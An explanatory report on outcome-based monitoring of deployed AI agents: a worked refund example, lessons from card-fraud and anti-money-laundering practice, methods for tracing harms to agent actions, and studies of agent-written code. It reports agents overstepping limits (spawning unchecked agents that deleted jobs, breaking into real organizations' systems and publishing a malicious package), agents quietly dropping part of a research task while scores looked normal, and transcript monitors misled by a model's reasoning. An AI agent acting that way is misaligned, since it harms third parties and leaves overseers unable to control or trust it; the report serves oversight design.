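# Outcome-based monitoring of deployed AI agents when misbehavior is only visible later

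## What outcome-based monitoring is and what it adds to checks on single actions

Outcome-based monitoring means overseeing deployed AI agents by watching the effects of their actions, such as a customer disputing a payment, an engineer reverting a code change, or a mismatch between two sets of accounts that should agree. It is meant to catch misbehavior that looks ordinary when the agent acts and becomes recognizable only later. It works alongside checks on the actions themselves, which are faster and can prevent harm.

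An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools. In the usual arrangement described by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a user states a goal in ordinary language and the system pursues it with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) treats being an agent as a matter of degree, based on how far a system can pursue complex goals in complex environments "with limited direct supervision". Limited supervision is a problem for monitoring because someone who hands over a task to save time will not watch every step.

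Shavit and colleagues give a hypothetical example that shows why timing matters. A user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. The purchase itself may have been in order, and the mistake appears only when someone compares it with the request. Shavit and colleagues list several parties who could have prevented the loss (the developer with a more reliable model, the deployer with an approval step, the user by not delegating purchases, the airline by requiring human consent), but all of these remedies come before the sale. A complaint after the refund deadline can't save this user any money, but it is evidence about what the same agent may be doing for its other users.

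### Three kinds of oversight

An action-level check evaluates a single action before or while the agent carries it out. It may be a fixed rule (no refund above $200), a prompt that asks a person for approval, or a classifier, which is a model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier for Anthropic's coding agent, aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. To compare it with human approval, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

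So automated checks on single actions can work well, and much better than a tired person clicking "approve". They can also block an action before it happens, which is better than discovering it later if it can't be undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible. But the commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous, so the 89% figure doesn't show how often a classifier would stop an action that looks harmless given only the information available at the time.

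In transcript review, a model or a person reads an agent's recorded actions and reasoning after the session. Reading the whole sequence helps because many failures are visible in the record but leave no trace in the final output, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which gives faulty reasoning, neglected tools and infinite loops as examples. The difficulty is that records can be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words.

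Models can do most of that reading, though people still have to look at what the models find. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes automated monitors that cover the majority of the company's internal agent use, a second stage that filters their flags, and researchers who then read about 50 transcripts a week. The monitors flagged two accidental mass deletions of computing jobs, but neither case reached a researcher. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from model evaluations. Even a complete transcript ends with the session, so it doesn't show what happens afterward.

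An outcome signal is evidence from an action's effects, such as a dispute, a reverted change or a failed reconciliation (a comparison of two records that ought to match). It comes from people and systems outside the session. Anthropic's April report mentions sources such as staff or models that review old code while working on something related, thumbs-down ratings in the app, emails, and posts on social media. Outcome signals arrive last, sometimes months after the action, when the money may be gone, but they can reveal faults that nobody foresaw. For example, a seller who has lost $80 will object to the loss without knowing how the agent went wrong.

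An output is what the agent hands over, such as a note saying that a refund met the policy. An outcome is what actually happens, such as the customer never returning the goods. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. The premise seems right, since a wrong note can read just as well as a correct one. The conclusion is harder to accept if supervision means approving each step, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused.

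Like output review, outcome signals can miss a bad procedure that happens to give a good result. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked. An outcome-based monitor would have had no evidence of it until the agent picked a less typical fly.

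### Why an action can look proper and still be wrong

A check on a single action sometimes lacks a fact that already exists. In an example from Anthropic, an agent uploads code to a repository, and the same command is routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public. More context can fix much of this problem. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it protects. On a new set of attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. More context can also expose the classifier to malicious content. To guard against this, Anthropic launched it without access to the results that tools returned to the agent, the news site The Decoder reported.

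Harm can also build up over many steps. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that permissions apply to single operations while consequences accumulate in outcomes, so a record might contain 47 approvals without showing what they were leading to. One $15 goodwill refund is unremarkable, but forty to the same customer, each for a different complaint, are a problem. Transcript review can catch this pattern if all the refunds happen in one session, but will probably miss it if each happens in a separate session.

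Other actions are right or wrong depending on something that has not happened yet. For example, an agent might refund a customer who promises to post the goods back. The refund is correct only if the parcel arrives; otherwise the company loses the money. More context or a better check can improve the odds of a correct decision, but nobody can confirm that it was correct until the parcel arrives or fails to.

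Finally, the harmful action may take place where no check is running. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is barred from some action but allowed to send email, so it emails a person to persuade them to do it instead. They recommend network controls that restrict the agent's outside interactions to monitored channels. More ordinary gaps in monitoring probably occur every day. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US standards institute NIST, report that employees may use AI services on personal accounts, which the employer cannot see. The employer then has no actions or transcripts to check, but the effects can still turn up in its own records.

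### The refund example and its numbers

The following chapters use one invented example. A large online marketplace has a customer-service agent that decides 100,000 refund requests a week. About 30 of these lead to a wrong payment that someone eventually reports. For example, a warehouse opens an empty return box, a seller contests the charge, or a bookkeeper finds that the company refunded the same order twice. The agent presumably makes other wrong payments that nobody ever reports.

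The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad. Here it is 30 in 100,000, or 0.03%. Suppose that the company has staff to examine 200 refunds a week, and that a monitoring system picks out the 200 most suspicious. A week might look like this:

| | Wrongly paid | Properly decided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 18 | 182 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 99,788 | 99,800 |
| Total | 30 | 99,970 | 100,000 |

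Alert precision is the share of examined alerts that turn out to be bad cases (18 of 200, or 9%). Recall is the share of all bad cases that the system catches (18 of 30, or 60%). The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that the system wrongly flags (182 of 99,970, or about 0.18%).

A precision of 9% is 300 times the base rate, although reviewers still waste their time on ten out of eleven alerts. If the staff instead picked 200 refunds at random each week, they would expect to find one bad payment about every 17 weeks.

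Low base rates can also make a system impractical even when its recall and false-positive rate look good. A system that catches 27 of the 30 wrong payments has 90% recall. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,970 good payments each week. Precision falls to 2.6%, and the staff would need to be five times as large.

A label is the verdict, right or wrong, that a case eventually receives, and verification latency is the time between the action and its label. If the agent pays a refund on 1 March and a seller successfully contests it on 12 April, the latency is 42 days. Until 12 April, the refund looks the same as a good one. Nobody writes in to confirm good refunds, so the company has to decide how many weeks without a complaint count as a verdict of "right". If a latency of six weeks is typical, the agent will have decided another 600,000 requests by the time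 one week's errors are found and, at the same rate, made another 180 wrong payments.

### Where the experience comes from

Outcome-based monitoring of AI agents has no settled method. Rao and colleagues held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems after release. They found that practitioners repeatedly asked for standards and guidance that do not yet exist. They also suggest that useful research from outside AI may be overlooked because it is framed differently. Two parts of finance are the natural place to look for such research.

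One is card fraud. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a typical system. When someone pays, the terminal checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit, and simple if-then rules refuse obviously suspicious payments, all within milliseconds. The card company authorizes the remaining payments but keeps checking them. Hand-written scoring rules and a statistical model compare each payment with the card's history and assign it a fraud score. For example, a payment made on a different continent less than an hour after the last one scores high. Investigators take the top alerts, call the cardholders and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. They can check only a few alerts a day and may start ignoring them if too many are false, so the model's precision matters most. Much of the fraud that these checks miss comes to light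 when cardholders read their statements and dispute charges they did not make, often weeks later. Those disputes are outcome signals, and they supply labels for payments that no investigator examined.

The other is anti-money-laundering monitoring, in which a bank looks for customers who are passing the proceeds of crime through their accounts. The bank's software checks weeks or months of transactions for patterns such as repeated cash deposits just under the sum that triggers an official report, or money that arrives from many accounts and leaves the same day. Each match raises an alert, and an analyst compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer's work and income. The analyst closes the alert if there is an innocent explanation and otherwise passes it on for a fuller investigation. If the activity still looks suspicious after that, the bank files a suspicious activity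 report with a government agency. The bank usually doesn't find out whether it was right, because the authorities seldom tell it and no victim complains, so for most cases the closest thing to a label is the opinion of its own staff.

Both fields have worked for decades on the problem the marketplace faces. They have to find a few bad actions among an enormous number that each look ordinary, with far too few people to check them, and they learn which ones were bad late or not at all. Both also face opponents who adapt to whatever the monitoring catches. The marketplace will too, even if its agent is honest, because customers will learn which stories get a refund.

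Monitoring agents differs from monitoring card payments for fraud. A card payment consists of a few standard fields (amount, place, time, merchant), while an agent's action can be anything from a refund to a rewritten database, so it is much less clear what counts as unusual. Agents are easier to monitor in one respect, because their operator can keep a transcript of how each decision came about, while banks have no such record for a thief. Errors also cluster differently, because the same model decides all 100,000 refunds. If it misreads one clause of the returns policy, it may do so for every customer whose request depends on that clause, and a single seller's complaint can be the first sign of several hundred bad payments.

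## How misbehavior by AI agents has come to light

During 2026, AI developers and testers published cases in which an agent had misbehaved. The checks running at the time rarely revealed the misbehavior. In one case people noticed the damage, and in another someone noticed that work was going slowly. Anthropic found four more cases when it reviewed old transcripts, sometimes months after the events. Nearly all the detailed accounts concern agents that developers were testing or using for their own research. Those settings differ considerably from a marketplace's refund desk, but several of the accounts give the dates needed to work out how late the discovery came.

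### A deletion and a slowdown

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on failures in the company's own safety processes. In one, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI or monitor it automatically, as the security blog ai.rud.is recounts in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic found out about these agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs (programs running or queued on the cluster).

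Missing jobs are about the easiest outcome signal to notice, because their owners will ask what happened to them. The delay before someone noticed was therefore probably short, although neither ai.rud.is nor Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a figure. If the same agent had only read files it should not have read, nobody would have seen a problem to complain about.

The deletion was enough to find the agent but not to explain what it had been doing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks in place, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

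In another case from the *Risk Report*, nothing broke. The essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic assigned several Claude agents to safety research. They were to look for training data that seems harmless to a monitor but makes a model trained on it misaligned, meaning prone to act against its developers' intentions. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. The researchers followed the scores, the datasets and the agents' summaries, and rarely dealt with the agents directly.

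One agent objected in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting bad data past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores continued to look normal. After three days someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that several agents had dropped part of the assignment.

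The scores measured outputs. The researchers wanted new techniques, but a polished version of a known technique can also score well, so the only sign that new ones were missing was the pace of the project. Ordinary businesses can easily make the same mistake. If the marketplace's agent approved every awkward refund request to avoid investigating it, a chart of requests closed per hour would look excellent but wouldn't show the skipped investigations.

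The researchers noticed something was wrong because progress was slow, and they learned what it was from the notebook. They were lucky that the agents had written down their reasons in plain words. According to the essay, the problem would be much harder to trace if agents stopped doing so.

People disagree about whether this was misbehavior. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had asked for something easy to misuse, and doubts the company should want Claude to comply. But he agrees that an agent that refuses should do so openly. The disagreement hardly matters for monitoring, because the operator believed for three days that work was being done when it wasn't.

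It matters how far an operator can rely on somebody noticing misbehavior. According to the essay, Anthropic argues that agents secretly holding back effort are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because a moderate slowdown does no critical harm and a severe one would be obvious at the level of the project. The essay objects that people who watch summary charts become skeptical only when a chart looks odd. Mowshowitz expects people to catch deliberate underperformance eventually, but is less confident that they will catch underperformance caused by a lack of motivation. The notebook case partly supports both sides. Somebody noticed within days, but the practice had already spread to several agents. The researchers also had an idea of how fast the work should go, which they might not have had on a task that nobody had done before.

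### Break-ins that came to light months later

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) summarizes the case but does not specify which company noticed first or how long detection took.

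The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April.

All three incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm whose test environment was used. In one incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI,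 the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an internal research model broke into another organization's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models, and the company has since acknowledged that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. It also reviewed a sample of transcripts afterward, but sampling is likely to miss events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those that Anthropic later searched. A random 1% sample would have had roughly a 6% chance of including any of the six.

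By the time of its announcement on 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and those two had not detected the activity either. Deleted records and stolen passwords become an outcome signal for the agent's operator only if somebody notices them, recognizes an intrusion and works out whose agent was responsible. Tracing the harm is much easier in the refund example, because a seller who has lost $80 knows which company to contact.

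PyPI came closest to raising an alarm. Its automatic security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the removal led anyone back to Anthropic. Anthropic found the incident later and informed PyPI's staff itself.

Anthropic was the first to notice, but only when another company's trouble prompted it to search. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the delay for the April incident was roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would have caught these incidents. That may be too strong, since nobody knows what a later review would have found, but the dates support the complaint. Once Anthropic looked for the right thing, it found the incidents in about a day. The evidence had been in the transcripts since April, and some of it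 was explicit. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, sees the same pattern in the OpenAI case, in which a model continued after its reasoning had flagged a problem.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic's search in July was incomplete. To move quickly, the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the set contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. It had gone unnoticed for about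 seven months.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is only partly reassuring, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The scan also would not have found an agent that did something harmful without going online.

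Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had found in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behavior. The classifier from its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents. A new set of monitors that read transcripts afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated and the monitors treated this as true.

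A reviewer who relies on the agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistakes. This is a serious weakness of transcript review, and the best argument in these cases for also monitoring outcomes. Fifteen real systems installed the package, regardless of what Mythos 5 had written about them.

Even after Anthropic found the incidents, its judgment of them changed. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. On 9 September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. The facts of the break-ins had barely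 changed in those six weeks. A company that trains or adjusts its monitoring on its first verdict may have to redo the work.

Discovery can also be quick. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with the models' normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately switched on. According to ai.rud.is, ten of the runs led to a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The institute published its findings on 4 August, so discovery took at most ten days. It had the advantage of knowing that its models were online, and OpenAI had made its disclosure only four days before the runs began.

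### Discovery channels and delays

| Case | Checks in place | What brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes jobs on an Anthropic cluster | None on the agents involved | The deletion | Not given, probably short |
| Agents drop part of a research task | Automated scores, agents' summaries | Slow progress, then a look at the shared notebook | 3 days |
| OpenAI models reach Hugging Face | Isolated test environment | Not given in Anthropic's summary | Not given |
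| Claude models break into three organizations | Test environment meant to be offline, review of sampled transcripts | Search of 141,006 runs after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems | Test environment meant to be offline, review of sampled transcripts | Assembling transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
| Models act against real targets in a UK government test | Normal safeguards removed | Not given by ai.rud.is | 10 days at most |

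The average of these delays is not a reliable guide to the typical delay, because the table includes only cases that somebody found and chose to publish. An incident from the summer of 2026 that takes a year to surface can't be in the table yet, so the longest delays are the most likely to be missing. Conspicuous damage is probably overrepresented because it is easier to notice. A monitor that has silently stopped running, as some of Anthropic's classifiers did for eleven months, produces no cases.

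Publication further limits which cases outsiders learn about, and in how much detail. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes, among other things, Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organizations and some details, partly at the organizations' request. That is a sensible courtesy, but it leaves other operators with less to learn from.

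Very few published accounts of misbehavior by AI agents come from ordinary businesses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR found the other 24 by having an AI agent search public documents, and included every incident that was described in enough detail. Of these, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 happened in real use, but none was published by a company that had only bought and used an agent.

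The split between the two developers presumably reflects how much each publishes, and doesn't mean that Claude misbehaves seven times as often. A shop that uses one of their agents has little reason to announce that the agent has overpaid people, and some reason not to, since other shoppers would learn what to try. METR's list also leaves out honest mistakes, which may well account for most of the wrong refunds in the marketplace example.

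Some evidence comes from customers' use, though it concerns misuse by people. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account against that customer, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Each request looked harmless by itself, as a single $15 goodwill refund would.

In 25 of METR's 44 incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR reasons that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That holds for these incidents, but it is much weaker evidence about agents in general, because people often discover incidents through intact logs. An incident in which the agent erased its transcript and nobody complained of harm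 would probably be missing from the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never caught.

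## Choosing outcome signals and tracing them back to an agent

Several of the discoveries in 2026 depended on luck, such as someone noticing that their jobs had been deleted or happening to open the right notebook. A company that uses agents every day needs to choose in advance which effects to watch, and to keep records that connect each effect to the agent that caused it.

### What makes a good signal

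A good outcome signal comes from someone with a reason to report it, arrives soon enough to limit further harm, is hard for the agent to influence, and can be traced to one particular action.

Card fraud does well on most of these tests. A cardholder who finds a strange $200 charge on a statement has a strong motive to dispute it, because doing so can get the money back. The thief can't stop the bank from sending the statement. Each line on the statement corresponds to a transaction number, so the bank knows exactly which payment the cardholder means. The weak point is the delay, which is often several weeks.

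In the marketplace, complaints from sellers are nearly as good a signal. A seller who has lost $80 to a wrong refund wants the money back and can give an order number. But a customer whom the agent has refunded twice will probably keep quiet. To find those cases, the company has to reconcile its accounts, for example by comparing the refunds it paid with the parcels its warehouse received. Reconciliation doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but it finds only the kinds of mismatch that somebody thought to look for.

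The table applies the tests to six common signals. The delays are rough and will vary between companies.

| Signal | Who or what notices | Usual delay | Can the agent influence it? | Does it point to one action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment dispute | The person who lost money | Weeks | Hardly | Yes, through the transaction number |
| Complaint | Any unhappy user | Hours to months | Yes, if it also answers complaints | Only if the user names an order or session |
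| Reverted work | A colleague who runs into the problem | Days to weeks | Partly, if agents also review the work | Usually, because the revert names the change it undoes |
| Security defect | A scanner, a researcher or an attacker | Minutes to years | Hardly | After a search through the code's history |
| Failed reconciliation | A scheduled comparison of records | A day to a month | Only if it can edit the records | Yes, if both records share a reference number |
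| Slow progress | A manager who knows the normal pace | Days or longer | Yes, if it writes the progress reports | No |

Complaints cover the widest range of faults, including ones nobody foresaw. But if the refund agent also answers complaints about refunds, it can talk a customer out of complaining or close the ticket. The company should send those complaints to a person or a separate system.

Slow progress is more of a reason to investigate than a label, as it was for the researchers who then opened the agents' notebook.

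### From a harm to an action

Suppose a seller contests an $80 refund on 12 April. The company looks up the refund number in its payment system and finds the account that issued the money. If the agent and the human staff share that account, the company can't tell which of them issued the refund. The agent and each of its sessions therefore need their own identifiers. The company should also record which version of the model, instructions and tools was running, because a fault in one version probably affected other customers too.

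Open-source software shows how easily such identifiers get lost. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI agents and found 850,157 commits (recorded changes to code) by Anthropic's Claude Code. Only 28,154 of these (3.3%) could be found by looking up the agent's own account. Most of the others came from a person's account and had a line in the commit message crediting Claude. OpenAI's Codex left only 843 identifiable commits, although another dataset lists 814,522 of its pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before merging). Developers often combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name. A marketplace can avoid this loss by having its payment system reject any refund without a session identifier.

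Next, the company needs a log of the agent's actions and their results. For each action, the log should contain the time, the session, the tool, the inputs and the reference number that the other system returned. Without the reference number, the company would have to match refunds to sessions by time and amount. The company also has to keep the log until the last reports could arrive. If sellers have 90 days to contest a refund, a company that deletes its logs after 60 days can't trace complaints that arrive after that.

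Logging everything an agent does is expensive. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that recording every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that the data is scattered across companies that don't share it. They recommend a common format for agents' records and more detailed logging where the risk is higher. They also point to network security, where companies may log only one data packet in 1,000.

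A 1-in-1,000 sample wouldn't work for tracing refunds, because with 30 wrong payments a week it would include one of them only about every 33 weeks. A better compromise is to keep a short record of every action, and to keep full transcripts only for large payments or for a limited time.

The company uses the log to list every action that could have led to the loss. The refund agent may have misread a photo, another agent may have marked the parcel as returned, or a warehouse clerk may have scanned the wrong box. For each action, someone has to ask whether the seller would still have lost the money if it had gone differently, and whether a careful person with the same information would have made the same decision. If the customer sent back an empty box and nothing indicated that it was empty, the payment was wrong but the agent made no avoidable mistake.

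### What would have happened anyway

A similar question comes up for groups of cases, since some refunds would go wrong no matter who decided them. Suppose the marketplace introduces a new version of its agent for clothing and keeps the old one for electronics. Contested refunds rise from 3 to 5 per 10,000 for clothing and from 3 to 4 for electronics. Something else, perhaps a new rule for sellers, probably explains the rise in electronics. If it affected clothing equally, the new version caused only 1 of the 2 additional contested refunds per 10,000 for clothing.

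Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It assumes that the two departments would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can fully verify. It also takes a long time to distinguish a small difference from chance. If the new version decides 20,000 clothing refunds a week, the difference is only two cases a week.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used this method at a software company that wanted to double its output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and compared changes in developers' work after they adopted AI tools with changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The share of a developer's pull requests that undid earlier work didn't rise with adoption.

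He and colleagues also checked whether developers returned to fix their AI-written changes. Busy developers open more pull requests of every kind, which would make a simple count of later fixes misleading, so they used new features as a comparison. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because they couldn't see whether the fix concerned the same files.

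### Tracing bugs in agent-written code

Software is probably the area where researchers have done the most to connect later harm to agents' earlier work. Version-control systems keep a dated history of every line. The 2005 SZZ method, named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, uses that history to trace a bug fix to the change that introduced the bug.

SZZ first matches commits with a project's bug reports to find the ones that fix bugs. For each line that a fix removes or changes, it looks up the commit that last touched that line. It then discards commits that can't be responsible, such as those made after someone reported the bug.

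For example, a shop's code gives free delivery on orders above $100, but should also give it on orders of exactly $100. A developer corrects the line on 3 June. An agent wrote that line on 10 May, so SZZ attributes the bug to the agent's commit. But if a colleague had changed the line's spacing on 20 May, SZZ would wrongly attribute the bug to the colleague's commit. And if the original code had no rule for $100 orders, the fix would only add lines, so SZZ would have nothing to trace.

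These errors are common. Linux kernel developers record which earlier commit each fix repairs. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used 76,046 of these records to test six versions of SZZ. Precision (here, the share of blamed commits that were responsible) and recall were both between 0.40 and 0.60. According to *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), tracing lines cannot work for nearly a quarter of the Linux cases, because the fix only adds lines (17.47%) or the bug came from a different file (7.20%).

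AI agents are much better at this. Risse and Böhme gave an agent the fix and a set of earlier commits to the same files (*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, 2026). The agent picked out short, distinctive pieces of text, searched the commits for them and read the matches. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 on Linux data, compared with 0.54 for the original SZZ and 0.64 for the best earlier method. This is accurate enough to compare thousands of changes, but a person should still check before blaming a particular one.

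The marketplace could try something similar by showing an agent a refund that was confirmed to be bad, along with the logs for that order. This agent should probably run on a different model from the one that made the refund, to reduce the risk of repeating that model's mistakes.

### Does agent-written code cause more trouble?

The earliest signal is whether a project accepts the agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 83.8% of agents' pull requests were accepted. Acceptance comes before anyone has used the code, though, and rejection is hard to interpret. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), only 126 of 353 rejected pull requests showed an observable agent failure. Others were duplicates or abandoned, and one third had no visible reason for rejection.

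Later fixes are more informative, but finding them takes two steps. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests from five coding agents for 30 days. They first looked for later pull requests in the same repository that were labeled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files, which gave a possible fix for 22.9% of the agents' changes. They then used a language model, checked against human judgments, to classify whether each possible fix repaired that specific change. Only 4.5% of the agents' changes had a confirmed fix, so about four in five of the changes flagged in the first step were false alarms.

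Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes made by agents and people over the same period and found that 3.68% of the agents' changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of the people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, which is quick for an outcome signal.

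Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories for about a year. Developers and agents changed or deleted agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones. But corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, affected agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. The data on reverts alone were too sparse to show a difference. A security scanner, which can detect weaknesses before any attack occurs, also found serious ones in agents' contributions at 1.51 times the human rate per line.

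Agents look better on other signals. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects, though OpenHands had a higher revert rate than people (1.38% against 1.03%). They also used a rough version of SZZ that checks who last edited a file before a human fixed a bug in it, and found that this was an agent less often than agents' share of commits would predict. But this method counts only bugs that people fix, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that made the change. The comparison may therefore miss much of the agents' faulty work.

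Some of the disagreement comes from whether researchers treat each line of code as independent evidence. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses of the same 854,139 lines. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed code from the agent Devin being modified sooner than human code. Only three showed this when the analysis allowed for similarities within a repository. One pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, so a single project could sway the result.

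The same mistake is easy to make with refunds. If 40 sellers complain about payments that all stem from one misread clause, counting the complaints as 40 independent failures would make a comparison between two versions of the agent look far more certain than it is.

Rahman and colleagues also found that the reason for a change is hard to determine automatically. Keyword rules counted one change that restyled code as a bug repair because its message began with "fix". When the researchers applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, agents' code received 32% less corrective work under keyword-based labels and 37% more under labels from a language model. Neither result was statistically significant. After correcting for labeling errors, they estimated that about a quarter of modifications to both agent and human code repaired a defect.

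Agents' code probably needs somewhat more repair than human code, but how much more is uncertain. Confirmed fixes are the best of these signals because they exclude the many changes that have nothing to do with a fault. Reverts are easier to count but depend on someone noticing the problem, so a flat revert rate is less reassuring when fewer people are reading the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%.

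### Disputes over purchases by agents

Payment disputes are a good signal of card fraud, but a weaker one when a customer's own agent buys the wrong thing. Card networks such as Visa sort disputes by reason, including fraud, processing errors, and goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, but an agent's mistake may fit none of these.

For example, when an assistant bought a plane ticket instead of cheesecake supplies, no thief was involved, and the airline charged the right price and issued a valid ticket.

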